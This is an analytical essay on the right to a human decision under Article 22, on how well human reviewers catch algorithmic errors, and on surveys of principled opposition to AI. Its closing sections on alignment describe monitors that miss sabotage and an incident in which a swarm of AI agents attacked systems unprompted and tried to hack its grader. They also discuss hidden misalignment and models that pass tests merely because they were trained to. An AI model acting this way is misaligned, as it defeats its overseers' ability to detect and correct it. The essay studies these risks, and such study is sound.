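National governments seem to have dropped the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' first compromise text no longer included the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include them among the 17 GDPR measures it lists. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not mention them either in its summary of the position governments agreed on 21 October 2026.

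None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must settle its own position before negotiations can start, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, so the Commission's wording could still be restored.

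### Huq's case against the right

Huq doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. His article is about decisions by governments, where he thinks the case for such a right is strongest.

He argues that the right can't rest on accuracy, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people. It can't rest on transparency either, since nobody can inspect another person's mind, and a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Nor can it rest on a right to reasons, because governments often act without giving any, as when police officers stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals.

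Huq's reply on dignity is less familiar. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic review by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes it at length. Huq argues that in a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger goes through your failings in public, perhaps in a couple of minutes, and may simply dislike you. He thinks an impersonal machine might be "more conducive to human dignity than any human-driven process". He also expects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children, and suspects the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

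Coglianese adds that people already like some automated systems. Customers who use eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who trade a lot have more disputes and would probably have returned anyway.

Huq also questions what a purely machine decision would be. People choose the type of model, select and label the data, and maintain the system. If any human involvement were enough, every decision would already satisfy the right. The right must therefore require a person to act after the machine has assessed someone, and Huq asks why the timing should matter so much.

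He would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would also protect due process, privacy and equality. If a tool is flawed, he thinks the government owes people a better tool rather than "a reliably unreliable human one". Improving a shared tool could help with scale as well as performance, since it improves every decision that depends on the tool.

### What a defender of dignity can say

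Huq describes a welfare office where officials treat people badly. Many defendants have also had overworked lawyers who barely read the file, but few people conclude that defendants have no right to a lawyer. Similarly, a defender of dignity can say that a rushed and contemptuous hearing violates the right to a human decision, and that the remedy is a better hearing. What our children will find ordinary also matters little, since people have got used to many things that were wrong.

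One of his examples also supports the other side. American police officers don't have to explain a street stop at the time, but the stop is lawful only if some officer had grounds to suspect that particular person, and a court can later make the police state those grounds.

Timing might matter because the engineers who built a model made judgements about data and error rates but had never heard of the person it now assesses. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Someone has to be able to notice that a case differs in a way the rules don't account for, and judge whether the difference should count.

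Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% risk of defaulting do default. If one borrower in ten defaults, a score that gives every borrower a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about any of them. Huq wants much more than calibration in this narrow sense, but even an excellent score treats people the same if their data are the same.

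This argument best supports a right to a human decision in cases such as sentencing or taking a child into care, where someone must judge what a person deserves or what would be best for a family. But Huq already says that machines shouldn't make morally charged decisions, so he and the defenders of dignity disagree less than his title suggests, and mostly about which decisions are morally charged. The argument gives little reason for a human to decide the case of the customer with the €10 phone contract, who needed a correct credit check more than anyone's moral attention. Article 22 covers decisions according to how seriously they affect someone, which is a poor guide to whether they call for moral judgement.

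Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, is harsher about the existing law. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he reviews the reasons people give for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" as well as in it. Some of that already happens when a committee approves a model or a regulator audits it. A strict intrinsic objector would reply that failing to secure something doesn't prove that people aren't owed it.

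### Three versions of the right

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 comparison, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those outside Europe that have endorsed some version of the idea. Many of these endorsements are only guidelines. The American one, a White House document from 2022, said people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate", a qualification that makes the commitment weak.

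The comparison distinguishes three versions, which differ a good deal in how far they meet each objection.

| Version of the right | Example | For someone who thinks a person should decide | For someone worried about shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision before a human | Britain's general rule since February 2026 | A person considers the case, but only after the machine has decided and only on request | Helps if many people complain and somebody compares the complaints |
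| Opt out in advance | The White House document of 2022 | A human decision for anyone who asks | Helps little if most people never opt out |
| Exclude machines | France's 1978 rule for judges | A human decision for everyone | Removes the shared model, along with whatever it did well |

Only the third version treats the machine's decision as wrong regardless of what the affected person thinks of it. It would also do the most harm if the machine made better decisions than the people replacing it.

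### Why reviewers miss mistakes

All three versions need people who can judge a case for themselves, and most governments already rely on such people to oversee algorithms. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Nearly half restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. Others emphasised officials' discretion to overrule the software or required officials to be meaningfully involved.

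Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to a computer when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. The people who followed a biased AI when choosing job candidates fit this pattern, as do the doctors who barely corrected a biased score. Green thinks such policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. Agencies and vendors can then blame a junior official for mistakes the official had little chance of catching.

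A reviewer who catches some errors can still increase the total number. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. If a reviewer corrects 10% of the 500 errors but also overturns 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, the review fixes 50 decisions and spoils 95, leaving 545 errors. If the software's error rate is *e*, review reduces errors only when the reviewer is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Useful review therefore gets harder as software improves, because this threshold rises from 19 times at a 5% error rate to 99 times at 1%.

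Review is much easier when the software is very inaccurate. In October 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the 40,195 claims flagged by the algorithm alone over two years were not fraudulent, or roughly 34,000 false accusations. When staff worked with the system, the share of false accusations was about 44%. The agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because the penalties for fraud were large.

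A process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is a disgrace, but Psyche is a little unfair to the staff when it compares that figure to flipping a coin. If they saw the same mix of cases, they must have upheld true accusations at about seven times the rate of false ones to bring the share down from 85% to 44%, though they may have seen easier cases.

Letting people appeal might not have fixed this. Psyche points out that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate organisation cancelled exams for about 175,000 students and used statistical predictions to help set their grades. If mostly wealthy families had challenged those grades, and reviewers had sometimes raised a grade that was correct, appeals could have made the results less accurate and less fair.

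### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer who clicks "approve" on 300 files a day satisfies neither objection. They haven't formed a view about any of the people in the files, so no person has decided in the sense an intrinsic objector cares about. They also let most errors through, and because they see the files one at a time, a fault that affects thousands of people looks like an occasional odd result.

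To satisfy the intrinsic objection, the reviewer would need to know the case, have the authority to decide differently, and be able to give reasons of their own. If the person has a claim to a hearing, the reviewer should hear them. It would also help if the reviewer formed a provisional view before seeing the machine's answer. European regulators already ask for some of this. Their guidance says that a decision falls outside Article 22 if the reviewer considers other factors in making the final decision. Such review is expensive, since a lender with a million applications a year would need about 140 full-time staff to spend 15 minutes on each.

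Reviewers who rarely disagree with the software aren't necessarily rubber-stamping its decisions, since it may usually be right. A better test is to slip in cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. People who object to AI decisions as wrong in themselves might accept a middling result if the reviewers had honestly considered each case, but it would greatly concern anyone worried about performance.

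Guarding against shared errors is a different job, and the person who does it need never study an individual file. They would need records of thousands of decisions, including those nobody appealed, and a way to find out which were right. They would also need to be independent of the company that sold the software and able to switch it off. Psyche argues for such audits in place of individual appeals. In Michigan, an auditor who had checked a random sample of 100 flagged claims in the first month would have found about 85 false accusations.

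Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. Most of these requirements address performance and scale. But the agency would also have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, and the public could reject one on that ground even if it passed every test.

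## What surveys show about principled opposition

Surveys, mostly American, give some idea of how many people would reject an algorithm on principle, as Green's proposal would allow. Most opposition to AI seems to depend on how well people expect it to work, but a minority object to particular uses and say no benefit would change their minds.

### From a general aversion to beliefs about performance

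In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked leaving these decisions to machines, even when things turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion by limiting the machine to advice and by describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

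A good outcome doesn't prove good judgement. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody is lucky, and the passengers may still want a different driver. Someone who thinks a machine can't feel may expect it to misjudge the next patient, which is a performance objection, or may think, like Asaro, that only someone who understands death should decide who dies.

Later researchers also asked people how well they thought machines performed. Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson had 9,000 people choose between a human and an algorithm to approve a loan or decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs*, people favored the human by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 for the release, even after controlling for performance. But their choices depended heavily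 on which they thought did the job better. For pretrial release, 56% of people who thought algorithms did better chose the algorithm, while 63% of those who thought humans did better chose the human.

Paulson thinks that proof of greater accuracy, with no loss on other measures, would probably be enough to win people over. That may be true of most people, but those who rated algorithms higher were only six points above an even split, while those who rated humans higher were 13 points above it. Something besides expected performance may draw people towards the human, or the second group may be surer of its belief. The belief could also follow from the preference, since anyone who hates the idea of an algorithm jailing people has a motive to think it inaccurate.

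Purcell and Bonnefon found in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* that people's acceptance of AI that rates their moral character is related to how good they expect the ratings to be. As the title suggests, people think they are too special to score, much as patients fear that medical AI will neglect whatever is unusual about them. In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 578 people, Schenk, Müller and Keiser found that moral acceptance depended on whether the decision-maker was described as an AI, a computer program or a human. A principle against machines making a decision should apply equally to an AI and a computer program.

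### Which jobs people would keep from machines

In a 2025 survey, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about whole occupations. Each person rated ten, picked at random from 940. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), respondents first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers with the main tasks of the job, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining AI that could outperform people at a much lower cost.

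Most people supported full automation in 30% of occupations with current AI, and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports 94% to 96% support for AI as an aid to human workers.

The figures of 30% and 58% count occupations rather than people, which may make the change look larger than it was. About 25 people rated each occupation. If 12 of them favoured automating it in the first scenario and 13 in the second, the occupation gained majority support because one person changed their mind. The same people also answered both questions in a row, and some may have felt they should give a different answer for a better machine.

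Friis and Riley used seven statements about each job to measure whether people considered automating it wrong in itself. One was that the job should stay "off-limits to machines" however good AI gets, and another was about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was doing the job. They averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. About 12% of occupations counted as morally repugnant to automate, meaning that their average score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. That margin is wide because each occupation had only 25 ratings. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.8 points, the margin is about 0.7, so a job with an average of 4.5 would be classed as ambivalent even though people leaned against automating it.

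*Performance or Principle*, by Friis and Riley, gives unusually direct evidence about judges. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces a list of ten of its scores, in which clergy have 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64. File clerks have only 2.17, while administrative law judges and hearing officers come just after the therapists with 5.62. These judges and officers mostly decide claims about government programmes, such as disability benefits, and seldom condemn anyone for a crime, so Duff's argument about blame can't fully explain their high score.

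The list doesn't include doctors or recruiters, but other surveys do. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in 20 countries rated their fear of AI in six occupations. heise's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions* reports that people in almost every country feared AI judges most, and that Americans were among the most fearful, especially about judges and doctors. Fear was greater when people saw a wider gap between the human qualities a job needed and what AI could do. That is closer to a worry about performance than a conviction that only people should do the job.

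The best evidence on AI recruiters comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which covers 100 uses of AI. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), Americans rated AI hiring without human review 2.73 on average and medical advice from unsupervised AI 2.98, both well below the midpoint. But when a person still made the hiring decision, most job applicants in the Philippines who could choose picked an AI interviewer.

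Athletes scored 5.52 for repugnance, nearly as high as judges. Most people wouldn't feel that a robot sprinter had wronged anybody. They would just see no point in watching it, because a race is meant to show what people can do. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the scale as measuring whether people think using AI is inherently wrong, but "off-limits" can also mean that using a machine would defeat the purpose of the activity.

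Even with the better AI, 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. Only 12% counted as repugnant, so at least 30% lacked majority support for some other reason. The obvious reason is unemployment, since the second scenario made AI both better and much cheaper than workers. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) report in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* that roughly six in ten adults across 29 countries worry that AI will take over many jobs. This objection concerns the scale of harm, and it would largely go away if only one office replaced its staff.

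Some people may also have doubted that the better AI would have good values. Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily more moral, so a machine that "outperforms" judges might still seem unsafe as a judge.

Rating a whole occupation also hides which part of it people want to protect. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications staff about their own work and found that they distinguished between tasks. One lecturer would use AI to find the key points for a lecture but not to write it, because the lecture wouldn't then be their own contribution. People who want a human judge may likewise care who decides the verdict but not who summarises the documents.

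### Opposition that ignores consequences

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, looks more closely at the people who object. Its latest version begins with an analysis of nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which found about as much moral language in headlines on AI as in those on vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This shows that newspapers discuss AI in moral terms, but a headline can use moral language to condemn a person who misuses AI, such as a man who swindles pensioners with it, rather than AI itself.

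In surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, romantic companions and legal tools. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents gave three kinds of answer that psychologists treat as signs of moral conviction. They said they would still object if the benefits were great and the risks small (consequence insensitivity), that a little of the use was as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and that it would be wrong even where people accepted it (universalism). If most opponents of every use answered this way, firm objectors would make up at least 3% of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22% for the most opposed.

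An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people who opposed legal AI disregarded its possible risks and benefits, as did most opponents of AI art and AI companions. No more than 44% of respondents opposed any one of these uses. Opposition to legal AI may be lower than the high repugnance score for AI judges would suggest because a legal tool might only help a lawyer search for precedents, and many people who would accept that wouldn't let a machine decide the case.

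These answers identify people whose objections are absolute, but not necessarily everyone whose objection is intrinsic. The table shows how people with different objections to autonomous weapons might reply.

| The person's view | Still wrong if the benefits are great and the risks small? | A little as wrong as a lot? | Wrong even where everyone accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines must never choose whom to kill, whatever the cost | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
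| It is wrong for machines to choose, but saving enough lives could justify it | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| It is wrong because people see it as contempt for the victim, as Sparrow argues | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Swarms of drones could massacre a city | No | No | Yes |

Someone with a defeasible objection would fail the test of consequence insensitivity, even though they think the act is wrong in itself. The test of quantity insensitivity helps rule out people who fear only mass attacks, because they consider a million drones much worse than one. But an intrinsic objector may also think a million wrongs are worse than one, and so would give the same answer.

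The surveys could also exaggerate principled opposition. A person who doesn't believe AI will ever be safe may refuse to imagine safe AI and instead answer about the AI they expect, as participants in the robot-court experiments seem to have done. Other people may overestimate how firm their views are. Many who condemned in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s as wrong in itself came to accept it after seeing healthy children born that way, and some of them would surely have told a pollster beforehand that nothing could change their minds.

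### One attitude or many

Opponents of one use of AI tended to moralise the others too. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for finding hidden variables that could explain a pattern of answers. A single factor fitted better than separate attitudes towards art, companions and legal tools. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral feeling about AI, which people then defend with whatever practical arguments are available. When asked for their reasons, people who moralised AI typically gave practical ones.

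If that's right, much of the public's principled opposition has little to do with the arguments philosophers make. Duff's view gives a reason to keep machines from sentencing burglars but not from painting sunsets. But a single factor doesn't establish where the feeling comes from. Distrust of technology companies or a belief that all these systems rely on stolen work would produce the same pattern. People may also write down practical reasons because they expect a stranger to find those reasons more convincing.

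Bautista and colleagues stress that reactions depend on the use. In their international survey, 57% of adults were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable about having a robot operate on them. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with the previous finding, because people can agree that some uses are worse than others while the same individuals are always the most opposed. Similarly, pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in history, even if everybody finds the history exam harder.

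The working paper's last study tested whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that the answers were sincere, because people gave up a benefit to act on them, in some cases well over a year later. It is weaker evidence that they were acting on principle, because someone boycotting AI companies over job losses would also use AI less, and so might someone who had never learned to use the software well. The task also concerned people's own use of AI, which is different from letting a machine decide about somebody else.

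### What makes a use acceptable

Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict how acceptable people find a use of AI from how they describe it. Each of the 589 participants saw 12 uses and ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was. In the version published in 2026, Eriksson and colleagues report that the five descriptions predict 91.4% of the variance in acceptability between uses.

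People who dislike a use might tick every bad description out of general hostility. To check this, the researchers compared the descriptions from people who accepted a use with those from people who didn't, and built a measure that weighted the two groups equally. The 91.4% also refers to averages, but differences between uses account for only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings.

All five descriptions contributed, which suggests that people care about more than consequences. "Unnatural" comes closest to an intrinsic objection, but it is vague. People might object to reduced accountability on principle or because they fear that nobody will correct mistakes. "Risky" covers both a wrong diagnosis for one patient and the end of civilisation, so the study can't separate objections about performance from fears about scale.

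### Dignity and catastrophe in the same survey

Most of these studies vary how well a machine performs or how much good it does, and include few questions about catastrophe. General polls come closer to measuring that fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it. But someone can want slower development without having a view on who should decide a parole case.

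Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a survey of about 1,500 Americans that would cover both objections. Each participant considers either autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without a human who can override the machine. They first choose between a human system and an AI system with the same results. The survey then offers an AI that is 1% better, and raises the improvement to as much as 100% for those who keep refusing. It also offers improvements in equal treatment and cost. People who refuse every offer are called "never-switchers".

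This would be more informative than asking whether anything could change someone's mind, because it would show how much improvement each person wants before accepting the machine. The choice with no difference in results is also useful because it would identify people with defeasible objections who later switch. Participants can also adjust a $100 donation to a group that opposes AI in their area, such as Stop Killer Robots, but they lose some or all of a 75-cent bonus if they change it. The sacrifice is real but tiny because only one participant's choice takes effect, so losing the whole bonus costs each person an average of a twentieth of a cent.

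One set of questions asks separately about human dignity, abuse of power, and escalation or systemic risk. The plan is to report each answer but also to average them, with others, into a "Moral Repugnance Index". The separate answers would be far more useful than the index for telling the two objections apart, because a person who fears an accidental war but doesn't care about dignity could get the same index score as someone with the opposite concerns.

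### Whether firm opposition is reasonable

Oldemburgo de Mello has moved from measuring this opposition to asking whether it is justified. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello grants that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and how people come to moralise things. An earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), makes the practical complaint that if the people who care most about the dangers of AI refuse to discuss it, other people will write the rules.

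Critics of firm opposition can also point out that certainty is a poor guide to truth. Large majorities in many countries have been certain that homosexuality is wrong, and evidence that it harms nobody didn't change their minds. When people object to AI in paintings, companions and courts alike, and keep objecting after every argument for their view has failed, their objection looks more like distaste than a principle.

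Refusing to weigh benefits is a mistake only if the benefits are relevant. Most people would say that no economic benefit could justify slavery, and nobody thinks worse of them for refusing to weigh it. Starting as a gut feeling doesn't discredit a belief either, since opposition to torture often starts that way.

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* defends the opposition while accepting part of the psychologists' diagnosis. Artists complain that AI doesn't truly learn from art or that companies trained it on pirated work. The essay argues that future models could avoid both problems and artists would still object to being replaced. It concludes that artists should stop relying on these complaints and openly defend a preference for humans.

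Such a preference is easiest to defend where human involvement is part of what people want. An example from Poznań University of Economics and Business is a funeral, which needs someone to be present as well as someone to do the work. A sentence for burglary may be similar, if Duff is right that it has to express a community's blame, but a credit check is not. Someone who objects to machine sentencing on principle can reasonably call a machine's accuracy irrelevant, but can't keep calling the machine inaccurate after it has passed fair tests.

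Principles that happen to protect the better-off also deserve suspicion. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. This doesn't refute the objection to a machine judge, since judges' salaries don't affect why a defendant might deserve a human hearing. But file clerks could fairly ask why so few people would feel betrayed if a machine did the filing.

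## What each objection asks of AI alignment

Alignment researchers can do much to address the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, because good enough evidence of safety would answer it. They can do much less about the objection that a person should judge the burglar, since it applies even to a flawless machine. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and the British government published several plans for keeping AI under control. Most of these plans are based on the danger, even where the proposed rules would also suit people who object on principle.

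### Evidence about rare disasters

A low average error rate does little to reassure someone worried about disasters, because a disaster may be too rare to turn up in testing. A company that runs 3 million tests without a severe failure can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. If customers then give the model ten billion tasks a year, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 10,000 severe failures a year. Even that confidence is justified only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

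Companies also run thousands of copies of one model and often use another copy to check their work. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one act of sabotage in ten. If the two failures are independent, one task in 100,000 is sabotaged unnoticed. But a monitor built from the same model may have the same blind spots and miss nearly all the sabotage. Testers therefore need to know how often the monitor misses the sabotage this model actually commits. Using another company's model as the monitor may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues found that large models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

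Copies can also do damage by working together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Tests of one agent at a time could easily miss this kind of group behaviour.

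Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's own models is low. Part of its case is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide from testers, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to stop most other kinds of misbehaviour from ending in catastrophe. But if severe misalignment throughout a model had gone unnoticed, the company rates its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the absence of such misalignment, which is the hardest part to check.

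METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the company was far from being able to rule out misalignment with confidence. Limited capability provides less reassurance as models improve. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

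Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. People who will accept AI only on good evidence should want reviews that the company can't veto. In his September essay, Amodei partly addresses this by promising outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.

Someone who fears misuse needs to know who can give the model orders, because a model that follows instructions would also follow a tyrant's. Preventing misuse requires protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. It also requires stopping any one person from directing a very powerful system alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI "in the hands of a few", but OpenAI is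 itself one of the few, so outsiders would have to audit its own use of its models.

### How long it takes to get the evidence

People who object to a risk because of its size have good reason to ask for slower progress if nobody can yet put a limit on it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead.

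Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the five things Amodei wants from legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. All these measures respond to danger, and none implies that it would be wrong for a safe AI to do AI research.

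Critics who share Amodei's fear think this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good management can make the risks small.

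The dispute is about how hard alignment is, and research could in principle settle it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's case for a pause would be much weaker if someone showed convincingly that AI could be built safely.

### What perfect alignment would leave to people

If alignment research succeeded completely, a court could ask an AI system to sentence a burglar and get a fair sentence. But if Duff is right that a sentence has to express the community's blame, the court would still have been wrong to ask. Better training therefore can't satisfy an intrinsic objector, who needs laws that limit what courts and other institutions may delegate, such as France's 1978 rule for judges.

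Developers can still help by building systems that leave certain decisions to people. Many systems already pass a case to a person when their confidence score is low. A parole system that passes on the 10% of cases with the lowest scores will probably make fewer errors, but an intrinsic objector would want a person to decide the other 90% as well, including those the system would get right with high confidence. A system built for this objector has to identify cases by the type of decision involved. In a parole case, it might summarise the prisoner's file and find similar cases without recommending release or refusal. A legislature has a better claim than a company's engineers to choose which decisions to reserve for people.

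People also have to remain able to make these decisions themselves. A judge who has spent fifteen years signing sentences written by software will probably be bad at writing one, and younger lawyers may never have learned how. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand for a similar reason. Courts could require judges to decide some cases unaided, though anyone who trusted the software and cared only about accuracy would find this wasteful.

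OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, meets some of these demands. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the five values, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In practice, this will often mean the agency of whoever is using the model. At a parole hearing, the user is the board, although the prisoner has the most at stake. Another of the values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. But a machine could consider a prisoner's circumstances carefully and still make the parole decision itself.

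OpenAI's main reason for the change is performance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. This reasoning is sensible if models will take those actions anyway. An intrinsic objector may worry, because the change prepares models to make more of the judgements that the objector wants to keep for people.

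Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must let people shut it down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the aim as meaningful human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The rules are mostly a response to danger, but someone who objects to AI decisions as wrong in themselves could welcome them too, since they don't depend on the model being unreliable.

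People can control a machine without making its decisions. A parole board could have the power to switch off its software at any moment and still let the software decide every case for ten years.

### Decisions that AI would make better

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public about whether people should keep making decisions that machines would make better. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic expect humanity to hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and often think it should. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. This is a good argument against someone who objects only because AI is dangerous. But it gives someone who thinks AI decisions are wrong in themselves no reason to change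 their mind, unless other considerations can override their objection.

According to Mills, Amodei said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depended on. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The two remarks are consistent if the objection gives way when enough lives are at stake. This is nearly the reverse of Article 22, which protects people from machines in the decisions that affect them most.

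Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from start to finish. This is an objection in principle, which would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. In the essay he published five days later, he argues almost entirely from danger, so someone who read only the essay could think good test results would satisfy him.

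On 30 November, the day of that essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His stated reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Evidence might one day show that this danger had passed, but a permanent rule makes no allowance for that. Either Burnham thinks the evidence will never be good enough, or his demand also rests on a principle he didn't state. The proposed "Manchester Compact" includes independent checks and disclosure of incidents, which suggests that danger was the main concern.

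### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any dramatic failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them. A government that depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight has to keep many of them fairly content. If AI does the work and brings in the revenue, the government has less reason to listen to them, and strikes no longer put pressure on it. Whoever profits from the AI can then use the money to change laws and public opinion, which weakens ordinary people further.

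Each step in handing decisions to AI might make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its managers with AI makes more money, and one that refuses may go bankrupt. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner wants while people as a whole lose their influence, perhaps permanently.

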